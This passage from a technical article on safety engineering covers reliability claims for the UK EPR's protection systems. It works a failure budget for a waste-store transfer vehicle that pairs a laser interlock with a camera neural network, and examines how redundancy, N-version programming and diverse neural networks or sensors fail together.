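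When EDF and AREVA tried lower, more credible values, the estimated risk from the reactor came close to the regulator's basic safety levels or exceeded them, so they needed another system to reduce it. The regulator suggested a hardware back-up and pointed out that the EPR at Olkiluoto in Finland already had one, which made it hard to argue that a back-up was impractical.

The companies agreed to add a non-computerised safety system that would protect the reactor if both computer platforms failed completely. It has four separate divisions and acts when two of them agree. Its manual controls connect by wire directly to the electrical switchgear. EDF Energy's *Pre-Construction Safety Report* gives the name of its platform as UNICORN, and EDF Energy lists the system as Class 2. The claims changed as follows:

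| Platform | Original claim | Revised claim |
|---|---|---|
| Teleperm XS | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| SPPA-T2000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Non-computerised system | None | 1 in 1,000 |
| Product, if all are independent | 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

The product of the failure probabilities is the same in both designs. The revised design is much better because no computer platform is claimed to be more reliable than the normal limit allows, and a software flaw that disabled both computer platforms would leave the third system working. But nobody can confirm a figure of 1 in a billion by testing, so the product depends entirely on how independent the systems are.

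### What the later review found

The regulator, which became the Office for Nuclear Regulation in 2011, accepted the revised design as suitable for construction, subject to further work, in *GDA Step 4 and Close-out for Control and Instrumentation Assessment* (2013). The companies had replaced the two-way link between the protection system and the main reactor controls with a one-way link, and had removed the two-way network connection to the Class 3 systems. They kept a small number of hardwired links into the protection system and had to show that none could stop it from working.

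The review also shows how difficult it is to establish that two platforms are different. The companies' own detailed parts analysis found hardware and software components common to Teleperm XS and the newer version of SPPA-T2000, which they had presented as diverse platforms since at least 2009. A diagram of the systems did not show these shared components. The companies committed to replacing firmware in one platform and a communications chip in the other, and to avoiding a further chip altogether.

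Several systems shared some equipment, such as the circuits that process sensor signals and the modules that pass commands to pumps and valves. The Office for Nuclear Regulation asked the companies to justify the reliability of any component that lines of protection shared, and the companies proposed different versions of these circuits and modules for different lines.

### A reliability budget for the transfer vehicle

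SFR-1 says that the vehicle shall stop before reaching a person in its path, "with a stated reliability". To state it, suppose that somebody enters the vehicle's path ten times a year, and that the site tolerates one collision in 10,000 years. If every failure to stop leads to a collision, then

tolerable probability of failure on demand = tolerable collisions per year ÷ demands per year = 0.0001 ÷ 10 = 0.00001

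or 1 in 100,000. This happens to be the claim that the regulator would not accept for Teleperm XS. If the vehicle relied on one computer-based detector, its safety case would have the same problem.

One collision in 10,000 years is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁸ an hour, which is SIL 3 in the last column. That column applies because ten demands a year is too many for the column for failures on demand, where 1 in 100,000 would be at the strict end of SIL 4. Probability of failure on demand is still the more useful measure for the camera, because the network's misses depend on who is in front of the camera rather than on how long it has been running.

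The team divides the target between the two detectors. It assigns 1 in 1,000 to the interlock and 1 in 100 to the camera channel. If either can stop the vehicle and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail on the same demand is

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

which meets the target. The interlock gets the harder figure because engineers can read its code and trace every line to a requirement. Neither claim exceeds the normal limit for a computer-based system.

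The budget also shows how much the vehicle depends on the camera. If the camera channel fails on 1 demand in 10 instead of 1 in 100, the expected collision rate rises to one in 1,000 years. To compensate, the team would have to improve the interlock to 1 failure in 10,000 demands. If the camera channel contributes nothing, the interlock alone has to achieve 1 in 100,000.

Independence is the weakest assumption, because the detectors' failure probabilities can't simply be multiplied if a single cause can defeat both. If such a cause defeated both on one demand in 10,000, perhaps because a stack of packages hid the person, the vehicle would hit somebody about once in 900 years.

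Shared equipment has the same effect. Suppose the brake relay fails without warning once in 50 years on average, a rate λ of 0.02 a year. If technicians test it every T years, a fault will have lasted T/2 years on average when they find it, so the relay's average probability of failure on demand is about λT/2. This is 1 in 100 with yearly tests and about 1 in 1,200 with monthly tests. The monthly figure just fits within the interlock's allowance of 1 in 1,000, but it leaves little for the scanner and the software. If the camera channel uses the same relay, the whole function's probability of failure with monthly tests can't be lower than about 1 in 1,200, however good the detectors are. The team would need a second relay and, for similar reasons, probably a second brake.

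The Office for Nuclear Regulation found that a few of the UK EPR's protection functions had missed their hardware reliability targets, and the companies proposed to change the design or the periodic tests. The same formula shows why more frequent tests help. They find broken parts sooner, but they would not help the camera's network because its weights do not wear out.

### How many tests a claim needs

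Suppose that a channel fails on a fraction p of demands. The chance that it succeeds on n independent demands in a row is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To claim with 95% confidence that the true figure is better than p, the team needs enough successes that a channel as bad as p would produce them at most 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p), which is about 3 ÷ p for small p

This gives the numbers below. The last column assumes a staged test every five minutes for eight hours a day, every day.

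| Claim | Demands without a failure | Time at ten real demands a year | Time with staged tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 30 years | 3 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 300 years | 1 month |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 3,000 years | 10 months |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 30,000 years | 8½ years |

Dividing the target therefore reduces the number of tests from almost 300,000 for the whole function to about 3,300 for the two channels tested separately. The entire saving comes from assuming that the channels fail independently, which the separate tests do not check. The combined claim is also slightly weaker, because 95% confidence in each channel's claim guarantees only at least 90% confidence in both together.

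A team can allow for one failure during the tests if it decides to do so in advance, but it then needs 473 demands instead of 299 to support a claim of 1 in 100. If it retrains the network to correct the failure, it has a different network and must start counting again.

The calculation requires representative test demands, meaning that each kind of demand occurs in the same proportion in the tests as in service. In the camera's test set, 83% of the people are standing, 15.5% are kneeling and 1.5% are lying down, and the network misses 2.7% of them. But a standing person may notice the vehicle and step aside, so the people who remain in its path could be 40% standing, 40% kneeling and 20% lying down. Even if its detection rate for each posture stayed the same, the network would miss 5.7% of these people.

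The demands must also be independent, so repeating one scene 299 times would prove almost nothing. A demand is a whole encounter, from when somebody steps into the path until the vehicle stops. Each encounter produces many similar images, so the 4,000 test images represent fewer than 4,000 demands. The team has to count encounters with different people in different places.

### Where a neural network upsets the method

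Apportionment requires a failure probability for each channel. In *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024), the Canadian, UK and US nuclear regulators wrote that "no method exists to quantify the failure probability of an AI component". They concluded that this makes it hard to rely on an AI component for any level of integrity, and that the integrity may have to come from how the surrounding system is arranged. If they are right, nobody can justify the failure probability of 1 in 100 in the vehicle's budget.

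The paper sets out principles rather than formal guidance, but later work for the UK regulator suggests that the difficulty remains. Adelard's *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* (2026) grades an AI component by how much its failures affect safety and how easily other equipment or people could detect them. It leaves out how often failures happen because this may be hard to determine, especially for inputs unlike the training data. The camera is high risk under this grading because missing a person could be fatal and the network's output looks the same as for an empty aisle.

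There is still a good case for estimating the probability statistically. The formula for failure-free demands does not depend on what is inside the channel, so it applies as well to several million weights as to a few lines of code. The camera's weights are fixed, so continued learning cannot make earlier tests obsolete, which was one of the three regulators' concerns. The camera channel also needs to achieve only 1 in 100, and testers can stage enough encounters to show this in a few days.

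Regulators have also accepted tests of this kind for conventional software that assessors find hard to examine. Much of the code in SPPA-T2000 was in assembler, a low-level programming language, with documentation in German. EDF and AREVA offered to support that platform's claim of 1 in 100 with a manual review of the key software and 500 extra tests designed on statistical principles. Passing all 500 would support the claim with more than 99% confidence, if the tests were representative. The Office for Nuclear Regulation was content with the approach but wanted more detail.

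The three regulators object that AI systems have too many internal states for testing alone to give significant assurance. This is a strong argument against trying to test every state, but a weaker one against statistical testing, which samples the demands without trying to cover the states, just as an opinion poll can estimate a vote without questioning every voter.

A poll has to draw from the right population, however, and here the objection regains much of its force. If wᵢ is the share of real demands of kind i, and pᵢ the chance that the network fails on that kind, its overall failure probability is

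p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₖpₖ

Suppose that 2% of the people who enter the path are visitors in grey coats, that none of them appear in the tests, and that the network misses half of them. These visitors alone bring the failure probability to 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, the camera's whole allowance. The team could pass all 299 tests without discovering this. Clothing is less of a problem for the interlock. A very dark coat might still affect the scanner, but engineers can measure how much light the coat reflects and confirm from the code that no later step depends on colour.

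The regulators' statement is therefore too strong if taken literally. A method exists, and it gives a sound number for a fixed network when the demands in the tests match those in service. In an enclosed store with controlled access, the team may be able to match them fairly closely by using site records to estimate who enters the aisles and why, then staging encounters in the same proportions, with extra tests for rare cases. This would be far harder on a public road. In either place, the number is only as reliable as the team's knowledge of the demands, and further testing from the same list of encounters will not improve it.

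The regulators advise keeping the consequences of an AI failure tolerable or having more robust systems deal with them. They single out uses in which a person has no time to check the output before it takes effect. The vehicle is one of these, because at 1 metre per second it covers the 3 metres to a person in three seconds. Adelard suggests that an AI function which stops a process, backed by a conventional system, could be among the earlier safety-related uses, provided the claim on the AI function is modest. The vehicle's budget broadly follows this pattern. A team that distrusts its estimate for the camera could assign the entire claim to the interlock or another conventional monitor.

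### Technology classes in ISO/IEC TR 5469

ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI from 2024, classifies AI components without assigning them a failure probability. It puts the technology into one of three classes:

| Class | Meaning |
|---|---|
| I | Engineers can develop and review it under existing functional safety standards. |
| II | Existing standards are not enough, but engineers can identify the properties it needs and methods to achieve them. |
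| III | Nobody knows a set of properties and methods that would reduce the risk sufficiently. |

A small decision tree whose rules an engineer can read might be in Class I. The camera's network could be in Class II if the team can show that its data requirements, tests and conventional back-up together provide the properties it needs. Otherwise, it is in Class III. Two competent teams could disagree about the class, since it depends both on the technology and on how convincing they find the available methods.

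The report combines the class with a usage level, which describes what the AI does:

| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, and can make its decisions automatically |
| A2 | Part of the safety system, but cannot make its decisions automatically |
| B1, B2 | Used only while developing the safety system, with the same distinction |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly |
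| D | Outside the safety function, and separated well enough not to affect it |

The camera is at level A1 because it can stop the vehicle on its own. Level C is easy to overlook. The three regulators give the example of an AI system that recommends less maintenance on a turbine. If the turbine then trips more often, the reactor has to shut down more often, which places more demands on its protection system. In the waste store, a learned route planner that sent the vehicle through busier aisles could raise demands from ten a year to twenty. The expected number of collisions would then double, even though both detectors worked as before.

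ISO and IEC planned a successor, TS 22440, in three parts covering requirements, guidance and examples. Unlike the earlier technical report, which could only inform, a technical specification can contain requirements that an assessor can check a project against. For a Class II camera, an assessor could then compare the team's choice of properties and methods with an agreed text instead of judging each project's choice from scratch.

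## Redundancy and diversity in conventional systems

The transfer vehicle's reliability budget assumes that its two detectors fail independently, meaning that the failure of one does not make the failure of the other more likely. Engineers bring a system closer to that condition mainly through redundancy and diversity. Redundancy provides more than one channel that can perform the same function, which protects against parts that break at random. Diversity makes the channels work by different means, which is meant to protect against a mistake that identical channels would share. The case for redundancy is fairly simple, but diversity is harder to justify, even for conventional software.

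### Identical channels and voting

Suppose that a laser scanner fails on 1 demand in 100, usually because a part has worn out, and that the team fits several identical scanners. It then has to decide how many of them must report an object before the vehicle brakes. A k-out-of-n arrangement acts when k of its n channels respond, so it fails when at least n − k + 1 channels fail. If each channel fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that the arrangement fails is

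P = Σ C(n, j) · pʲ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = n − k + 1 to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j channels from n. With p = 0.01, this gives:

| Arrangement | Fails to stop if | Chance of failing to stop | Stops needlessly if |
|---|---|---|---|
| One scanner | It fails | 1 in 100 | It gives a false alarm |
| One out of two | Both fail | 1 in 10,000 | Either gives a false alarm |
| Two out of three | Two or more fail | 1 in 3,400 | Two give a false alarm together |
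| Two out of four | Three or more fail | 1 in 250,000 | Two give a false alarm together |

A two-out-of-three arrangement fails to stop the vehicle about three times as often as a one-out-of-two arrangement, but rarely stops the vehicle unnecessarily. Unnecessary stops matter in the waste store because an operator has to reset the vehicle after every stop, perhaps by walking into the aisle. The UK Office for Nuclear Regulation's guide for inspectors, *Redundancy, Diversity, Segregation and Layout of Structures, Systems and Components* (2023), gives a similar example. A second pressure-relief valve helps if the first sticks shut, but it could also open by mistake.

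The fourth channel is useful during maintenance. If one of four scanners is away for repair and another breaks, the remaining two can still provide the two votes required. A two-out-of-three system would have only one working scanner left. The UK EPR's non-computerised safety system uses two-out-of-four voting.

### Shared causes and the beta factor

These figures assume that scanners fail independently. The ONR guide lists four ways in which redundant channels can fail together. They can depend on the same supply, such as one battery. They can be in the same place, where one leak can soak them all. They can have the same internal weakness, or the same person can make the same mistake on each. The guide describes a power station where inadequate maintenance had let a large number of safety systems corrode, some so badly that people debated whether they would still work.

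The simplest way to allow for shared causes is the beta factor, β, which is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause that disables the other channels too. For one out of two,

P = ((1 − β)p)² + βp

The first term is the chance that both channels fail for separate reasons, and the second is the chance that both fail from a shared cause. With p = 0.01 and an assumed β of 5%, the first term is about 0.00009 and the second is 0.0005. The pair fails on about 1 demand in 1,700 instead of 1 in 10,000, and most of those failures come from the shared cause.

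| Arrangement | Independent failures | With β = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| One out of two | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Two out of three | 1 in 3,400 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Two out of four | 1 in 250,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

IGEM, the professional body for gas engineers, notes that the basic model applies to simple one-out-of-two redundancy. The last two rows extend it by assuming that a shared cause always disables every scanner. The failure rate then can't fall below βp, or 1 failure in 2,000 demands, however many scanners are used. The team would gain more by reducing β than by adding scanners, for example by giving each scanner its own power supply.

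Identical copies offer almost no protection against programming mistakes. If a programmer typed 300 instead of 3000 in the interlock, three copies of the program would all ignore a person 2 metres away, and voting would not catch the error. For this kind of failure β is practically 1, so the team needs a channel that does not contain the same mistake.

### Limits in UK nuclear regulation

ONR's inspectors judge safety cases against its Safety Assessment Principles. Under Principle EDR.3 of the current edition, a safety case should explicitly address common-cause failure wherever it relies on redundant or diverse components for high reliability. The ONR guide also sets a cut-off on the reliability that a team may claim for a single system, however many redundant channels it contains. The cut-off is typically between 1 failure in 1,000 demands and 1 in 100,000, and ONR accepts stronger claims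 only in exceptional cases.

Beyond the cut-off, the guide says a team should consider more than one diverse system. It also says there should generally be at least two diverse systems for any fault likely to happen more than once in 1,000 years. People enter the vehicle's path ten times a year, and the target is 1 failure in 100,000 demands, so both criteria favour two different detectors over several identical ones.

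ONR is now rewriting the principles. ONR's *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026) opened a consultation that ran from 27 July to 18 September and gave December as the expected date for the final version. The draft, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), makes the lesson of the beta factor explicit by stating that the possibility of a common-cause failure, rather than the number of redundant trains, limits overall reliability. Several of its other principles bear on the vehicle:

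| Draft principle | Expectation | For the transfer vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| EDS.6 | No single random failure stops the main system for an important function, even during permitted maintenance | A spare scanner, relay and brake |
| EDS.10 | The main system for such a function detects faults in diverse ways, preferably from different variables | Distance from the scanner, appearance from the camera |
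| EDS.21 | If a team cannot demonstrate the reliability of one programmable system, it may use diverse systems and set each a lower target | 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 instead of 1 in 100,000 |

EDS.21 comes closest to permitting the vehicle's budget, but it requires the team to support a claim that the two systems have no systematic faults in common. The draft suggests using different technologies as one way to do this. Under the draft, engineers should also be able to trace the requirements on each safety measure back to the hazard analysis, so adding a second channel does not remove the need for a trace in the first.

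### Twenty-seven versions of one program

The most direct way to make software diverse is to have separate teams write it from the same specification, a technique called N-version programming. The versions run side by side, and the system either takes a majority vote or treats disagreement as a fault. The Airbus A310 compared two programs that controlled its slats and flaps, and disconnected the system if their outputs differed by too much for too long. Swedish State Railways used two programs for signals around Gothenburg, and the signals turned red if the programs disagreed. Reliability calculations usually assumed that independently written programs would also fail independently.

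*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of this assumption. Students wrote 27 versions of a program, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine. The program had to decide from radar echoes whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming object. It checked fifteen conditions, such as whether a group of echoes would fit inside a circle of a given radius, and returned 241 results, including the launch decision. Knight and Leveson could remove ambiguities from the specification because an earlier experiment had exposed them.

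The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each received fifteen sample inputs with the right answers, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different 200 for every program, because a common set could have removed the same faults from all of them. They then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a 28th program that had already undergone several million tests. If unusual radar echoes arrived every ten minutes, a million would represent about twenty years of service.

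Individually, the programs were very good. Six never failed, the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. To see how many joint failures independence would predict, let P₀ be the chance that no program fails on a given input and P₁ the chance that exactly one does. The chance that two or more fail is then

P = 1 − P₀ − P₁

From the programs' individual failure rates, this comes to about 126 inputs in a million. The actual number was 1,255, ten times as many, and on more than half of these at least three programs failed. On two inputs, eight of the 27 failed together. Knight and Leveson measured the discrepancy with

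z = (K − nP) / √(nP(1 − P))

where n is the number of tests and K the number of joint failures. They could reject independence with 99% confidence if z was above 2.33, and it was 100.51.

One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine failed on all of them. If the two programs failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would be less than one. Shared teachers do not explain the result, since the programs came from opposite sides of the country.

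About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs. Some were mistakes that many people might make. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can calculate the angle between them, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot one of these two cases. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the rest of their programs differed. Still, the first version failed every time the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can give the wrong answer when a computer rounds the numbers.

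Extra versions still helped. According to Knight and Leveson's later figures, groups of three failed on an average of about 40 inputs in a million, compared with 700 for a single program. If failures had been independent, the same individual failure rates would have given about 1 in a million. A safety case that assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the system's failure rate by a factor of about forty.

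### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students. Knight and Leveson answered them in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which quotes their objections at length.

The critics pointed to a UCLA experiment with six program versions, which seemed to give a different result. Its researchers removed 82 faults before accepting the programs, and only one pair of those faults was identical. Knight and Leveson replied that the UCLA researchers had counted identical faults, whereas a voting system depends on whether programs fail on the same input. In their own experiment, quite different faults had often caused joint failures. They also noted that UCLA's later tests uncovered five more faults, two of them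 identical.

The critics also called the experiment casual because the programmers were students, the specification was only six pages long, and 200 tests were too few for critical software. Knight and Leveson agreed that their procedures would not have been sufficient for life-critical software, but pointed out that the programs still had low failure rates. They argued that UCLA's 64-page specification left programmers less room to differ because it prescribed algorithms and data structures. The results of a later NASA experiment, which used twenty programs from four universities and involved one of the critics, also contradicted the assumption that programs fail independently.

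Another objection was that a voting system gives a wrong answer only if several versions make the same error. This is a fair point about numerical outputs. If two programs calculate different wrong altitudes, for instance, comparing them reveals an error. But comparison does not help the interlock, whose output is either "brake" or "do not brake", because two versions that both fail to brake for a person always agree.

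Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument about independence, because none of the studies they compared had tested for independence and found it. But a few hundred lines of student code cannot show how often failures would coincide in two industrial systems, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the program they studied. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a 2005 paper by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom was among the critics, still called the correlation of faults "a debatable topic".

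### Why programs written separately fail together

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, offer an explanation that does not require contact between the programmers. Some inputs are harder to handle than others. Among all the programs people might write for a given specification, let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. This share measures the difficulty of x. Now suppose two programs are chosen at random, independently of each other.

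On a particular input x, each program fails with probability θ(x), so both fail with probability θ(x)². To get the overall chance, we average this over all inputs, counting each as often as it occurs in service:

P(both fail) = E[θ²]

where E stands for the average. The variance of the difficulty is Var(θ) = E[θ²] − (E[θ])², so

P(both fail) = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the probability that both programs would fail if their failures were independent. The second term is zero if every input is equally difficult and positive otherwise. When difficulty varies, two programs developed separately from the same specification therefore fail together more often, on average, than they would if their failures were independent.

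A small difference in difficulty can have a large effect. Suppose that 10% of programs fail on each of the hardest 1% of inputs, and that 0.01% fail on each of the rest:

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One program fails | 0.01 × 0.1 + 0.99 × 0.0001 | 0.0011 |
| Both fail, if independent | 0.0011² | 1.2 in a million |
| Both actually fail | 0.01 × 0.1² + 0.99 × 0.0001² | 100 in a million |

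The pair fails about 80 times as often as independence predicts. When the first program fails, the input is probably hard, so the second program's chance of failing is about 1 in 11, compared with 1 in 910 overall. Adding the second version still reduces failures by a factor of 11. As defined in the earlier calculation, β is about 9% for this pair, even though the two programs share no parts and their programmers never met.

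Majority voting can make failure more likely on inputs where most programs share a misunderstanding, because the voter then tends to select the wrong output. If 60% of programs fail on such an input, at least two of three chosen at random will fail on it about 65% of the time.

The model explains joint failures better than it predicts them. Knight and Leveson needed 27 programs to estimate roughly which inputs were difficult, and a project with two programs cannot measure the variance. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. For example, if both teams use the same tests, they will correct their programs on the same inputs and leave the same inputs untested.

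Cost used to keep N-version programming rare. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post, reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models can write extra versions cheaply. The variance term remains, however, and versions written by one model might share more mistakes than versions written by 27 students.

### Methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's two programs come from the same population, so the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extend the model to versions that teams develop by deliberately different methods. If method A has difficulty θ_A(x) and method B has difficulty θ_B(x), the same reasoning gives

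P(both fail) = E[θ_A · θ_B] = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, Cov, is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. Unlike a variance, it can also be negative, when inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. The two methods are then less likely to fail together than if their failures were independent.

In the worked case, suppose that the second program uses a different method and has its own hardest 1% of inputs, none of which are hard for the first. Each program still fails on 0.11% of inputs, but they both fail on the same input only about 0.2 times in a million. This rate is nearly 500 times lower than for two programs with the same hard inputs, and about six times lower than if the programs failed independently.

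The scanner and the camera have some of this advantage. Dim light is hard for the camera but hardly affects the scanner, which supplies its own light. But a person mostly hidden behind packages is hard for both. Suppose that 1% of encounters are of this kind, and that the interlock misses 5% of these people and the camera channel misses 50%. Suppose also that their other failures are spread evenly over the remaining encounters, so that each detector just meets its allowance of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100. The hidden people alone then contribute

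0.01 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.00025

to the chance that both fail, which is 25 times the target for the whole function. The vehicle would hit somebody about once in 400 years instead of once in 10,000, even though each detector had passed its own test.

The team could check for this by testing the two detectors together, but that would require the almost 300,000 demands that dividing the target was meant to avoid. Butler and Finelli similarly conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment could justify assuming independence for software with extreme reliability targets.

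Searching for shared weaknesses is more practical. The team would probably see no joint failures in 300 ordinary encounters, where the expected number is less than 0.1, but would expect seven or eight in 300 staged encounters with people who are mostly hidden. A few days of testing could therefore expose the problem, but only if somebody had thought to test with people hidden behind the packages.

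## Redundancy and diversity among neural networks

The transfer vehicle's reliability budget allows the camera channel to fail on 1 demand in 100. Once the team has collected and labelled its images, training a second network takes little extra work. If the pair failed on only 1 demand in 10,000, the vehicle would easily meet its target. The pair can achieve that rate only if the two networks rarely miss the same people.

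A copy of the first network is the easiest second network to make, but it would miss the same people. It protects only against hardware faults, such as a memory error that changes a weight in one of the computers. The copy doesn't have to be exact for this purpose. *Envisioning a Safety Island to Enable HPC Devices in Safety-Critical Domains* (2023) describes pairing a large, precise chip with a cheaper, less precise one that can detect large deviations in the first chip's predictions.

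To protect against a network's own mistakes, the team needs networks that differ from one another. Engineers call this N-version machine learning, after N-version programming. *Safety design concepts for statistical machine learning components* (2020) recommends at least three components and two ways to make them different: design-level diversity, which gives each component a different model, training data and development team, and function-level diversity, which uses different kinds of input. *On Neural Networks Redundancy and Diversity for Their Use in Safety-Critical Systems* (Brando, Serra et al., 2023) also proposes redundancy and diversity as a way to reconcile deep learning with functional safety standards. How much redundancy and diversity help depends on how many errors the networks still share.

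### The cost of shared misses

Suppose two detectors each miss 1% of people, and the vehicle brakes if either reports someone. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person 0.01 × 0.01 of the time, or once in 10,000. But if the second detector misses half of the people the first misses, both miss the same person 0.01 × 0.5 of the time, or once in 200. Adding the second detector then only halves the number of misses, instead of achieving the hundredfold reduction claimed in the safety case.

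A correlation, ρ, measures this overlap. It is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the detectors always miss the same people. For two detectors that each fail with probability p,

P(both fail) = p² + ρ · p · (1 − p)

With p = 0.01, this gives:

| Correlation | Both miss the same person | Improvement over one detector |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 times |
| 0.01 | 1 in 5,000 | 50 times |
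| 0.1 | 1 in 900 | 9 times |
| 0.5 | 1 in 200 | 2 times |
| 0.7 | 1 in 140 | 1.4 times |

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021) point out in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* that when p is small, the second term is much larger than the first. The improvement can therefore never exceed about 1/ρ, however good the individual detectors are.

Some ways of reporting the overlap make it look less serious. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), which studies a different task, voting among programs written by language models, measures what fraction of the reliability gain expected under independence is achieved. By this measure, the two detectors that share half of their misses achieve about 50% of the expected gain, because they detect 99.5% of people instead of the predicted 99.99%. But they miss 50 times as many people as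 predicted in the safety case.

### Different seeds, architectures and training data

The smallest useful change is to train the same design again from a different random seed, but this achieves little. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 this way. Each was wrong on about 24% of ordinary photos, and any two gave different answers on 16%. Only one of the two could therefore be wrong on at most 16% of the photos, so both were wrong on at least 16%, compared with about 6% if their errors were independent. This means each copy was wrong on at least two thirds of the photos that the other got wrong.

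Gottschalk and colleagues compared the seed with larger changes. They trained pairs of small networks to recognise handwritten letters and, separately, to sort small photos into ten classes. The two networks in a pair had either the same or separate training images, the same architecture or one with an extra layer, and the same or a different method of choosing random starting weights. These are four of the eight combinations:

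| Differences between the two networks | Letters: correlation | Letters: average accuracy | Photos: correlation | Photos: average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random starting weights only | 0.71 | 91.2% | 0.73 | 72.3% |
| Architecture | 0.71 | 91.1% | 0.74 | 72.1% |
| Training images | 0.58 | 89.7% | 0.66 | 66.1% |
| Training images, architecture and starting method | 0.58 | 89.6% | 0.65 | 66.3% |

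Only separate training images clearly lowered the correlation, and even that is less useful than it looks because the networks with separate images were also less accurate. Putting these averages into the formula above gives a joint failure rate of about 6.5% for letters, whether the networks differed in everything or only in their starting weights. For photos, the rate rose from about 22% when only the starting weights differed to 26% when everything did. Lowering the correlation does not reduce joint failures if it only adds new errors to one network and leaves the shared ones in place.

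The overlap was greatest on the images the networks were most confident about. Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by confidence, and in the most confident groups the correlation was at or close to 1. The few errors there may have come from letters that look like other letters, or from wrong labels. Either way, a safety check that accepts a result whenever two networks confidently agree would miss these errors.

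They also tried to make the networks differ during training by penalising each one for giving the same wrong answer as the other. A mild penalty reduced the correlation to around 0.5 and raised the pair's combined accuracy on letters by almost one percentage point, from 93.5%. A severe penalty brought the correlation below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to 72%.

These networks had only a few layers, and one extra layer is a small change of architecture. Nagao and Machida (2026), in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection*, tested seven object detectors of much more varied design on images from a driving simulator. They counted an object as an error for a detector if the detector missed it or reported something that was not there. The first column below comes from their results, and the other two follow from the totals they published:

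| Pair of detectors | Both wrong | Expected if independent | Share of one detector's errors that the other repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv8n and YOLOv11n | 14.5% | 3.6% | 77% |
| YOLOv8n and RT-DETR | 9.6% | 3.4% | 52% |
| FCOS and SSD | 7.1% | 3.9% | 36% |

The two YOLO detectors belong to one family and share about three quarters of their errors. FCOS and SSD, the pair with the fewest joint errors, share only about a third. Architecture can therefore affect the overlap considerably, but a description of the design doesn't reliably predict by how much. RetinaNet and FCOS use the same kind of network to extract features from the image, and they share 51% of their errors. RetinaNet and SSD use different kinds and share 55%. The team therefore has to measure the overlap for the pair it intends to install.

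### Different views and sensors

Redundancy can also come from giving the same network several views of a scene. Nagao and Machida gave YOLOv8n images from up to five cameras mounted 30 centimetres apart on the simulated car. With one camera, the network was wrong about 19.4% of objects. With two cameras, both results were wrong for 15.5% of objects, and with five, all the results were wrong for 9.7%. When five different detectors used one camera, all of them were wrong for only 4.4%. Moving the camera slightly changes the image a little, but the network still has the same weaknesses.

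Larger changes of view reduced the overlap further. Gottschalk and colleagues trained five networks on digits in three dimensions, each network seeing them from a different angle. The average correlation was only 0.24. However, each network alone was right only 70% to 82% of the time, and all five failed together on about 3% of digits, when independence would predict about 0.1%. They warn that these toy sensors can't show how physically different ones, such as cameras, lidar and radar, would perform. (Lidar measures distance with laser pulses, like the vehicle's scanner.)

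Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, provide evidence from real sensors. They ran one neural network on camera images and another on lidar data from the same streets, and recorded which of them found each of 187,544 labelled objects. Their results make it possible to calculate what independence would have predicted:

| Objects | Camera network misses | Lidar network misses | Both miss | Expected if independent | Correlation |
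|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% | 0.16 |
| 10 to 30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% | 0.29 |
| 30 to 50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% | 0.36 |
| Beyond 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% | 0.51 |
| All pedestrians | 57.9% | 50.8% | 37.1% | 29.4% | 0.31 |

The miss rates are high partly because they include distant and hidden objects and count a badly placed box as a miss. The correlations are mostly well below those for networks that use the same sensor. Within 10 metres, the range that matters to the transfer vehicle, the lidar network found 72% of the objects that the camera network missed. For redundancy, a second network that uses a different sensor is therefore a better choice than one trained with a different seed.

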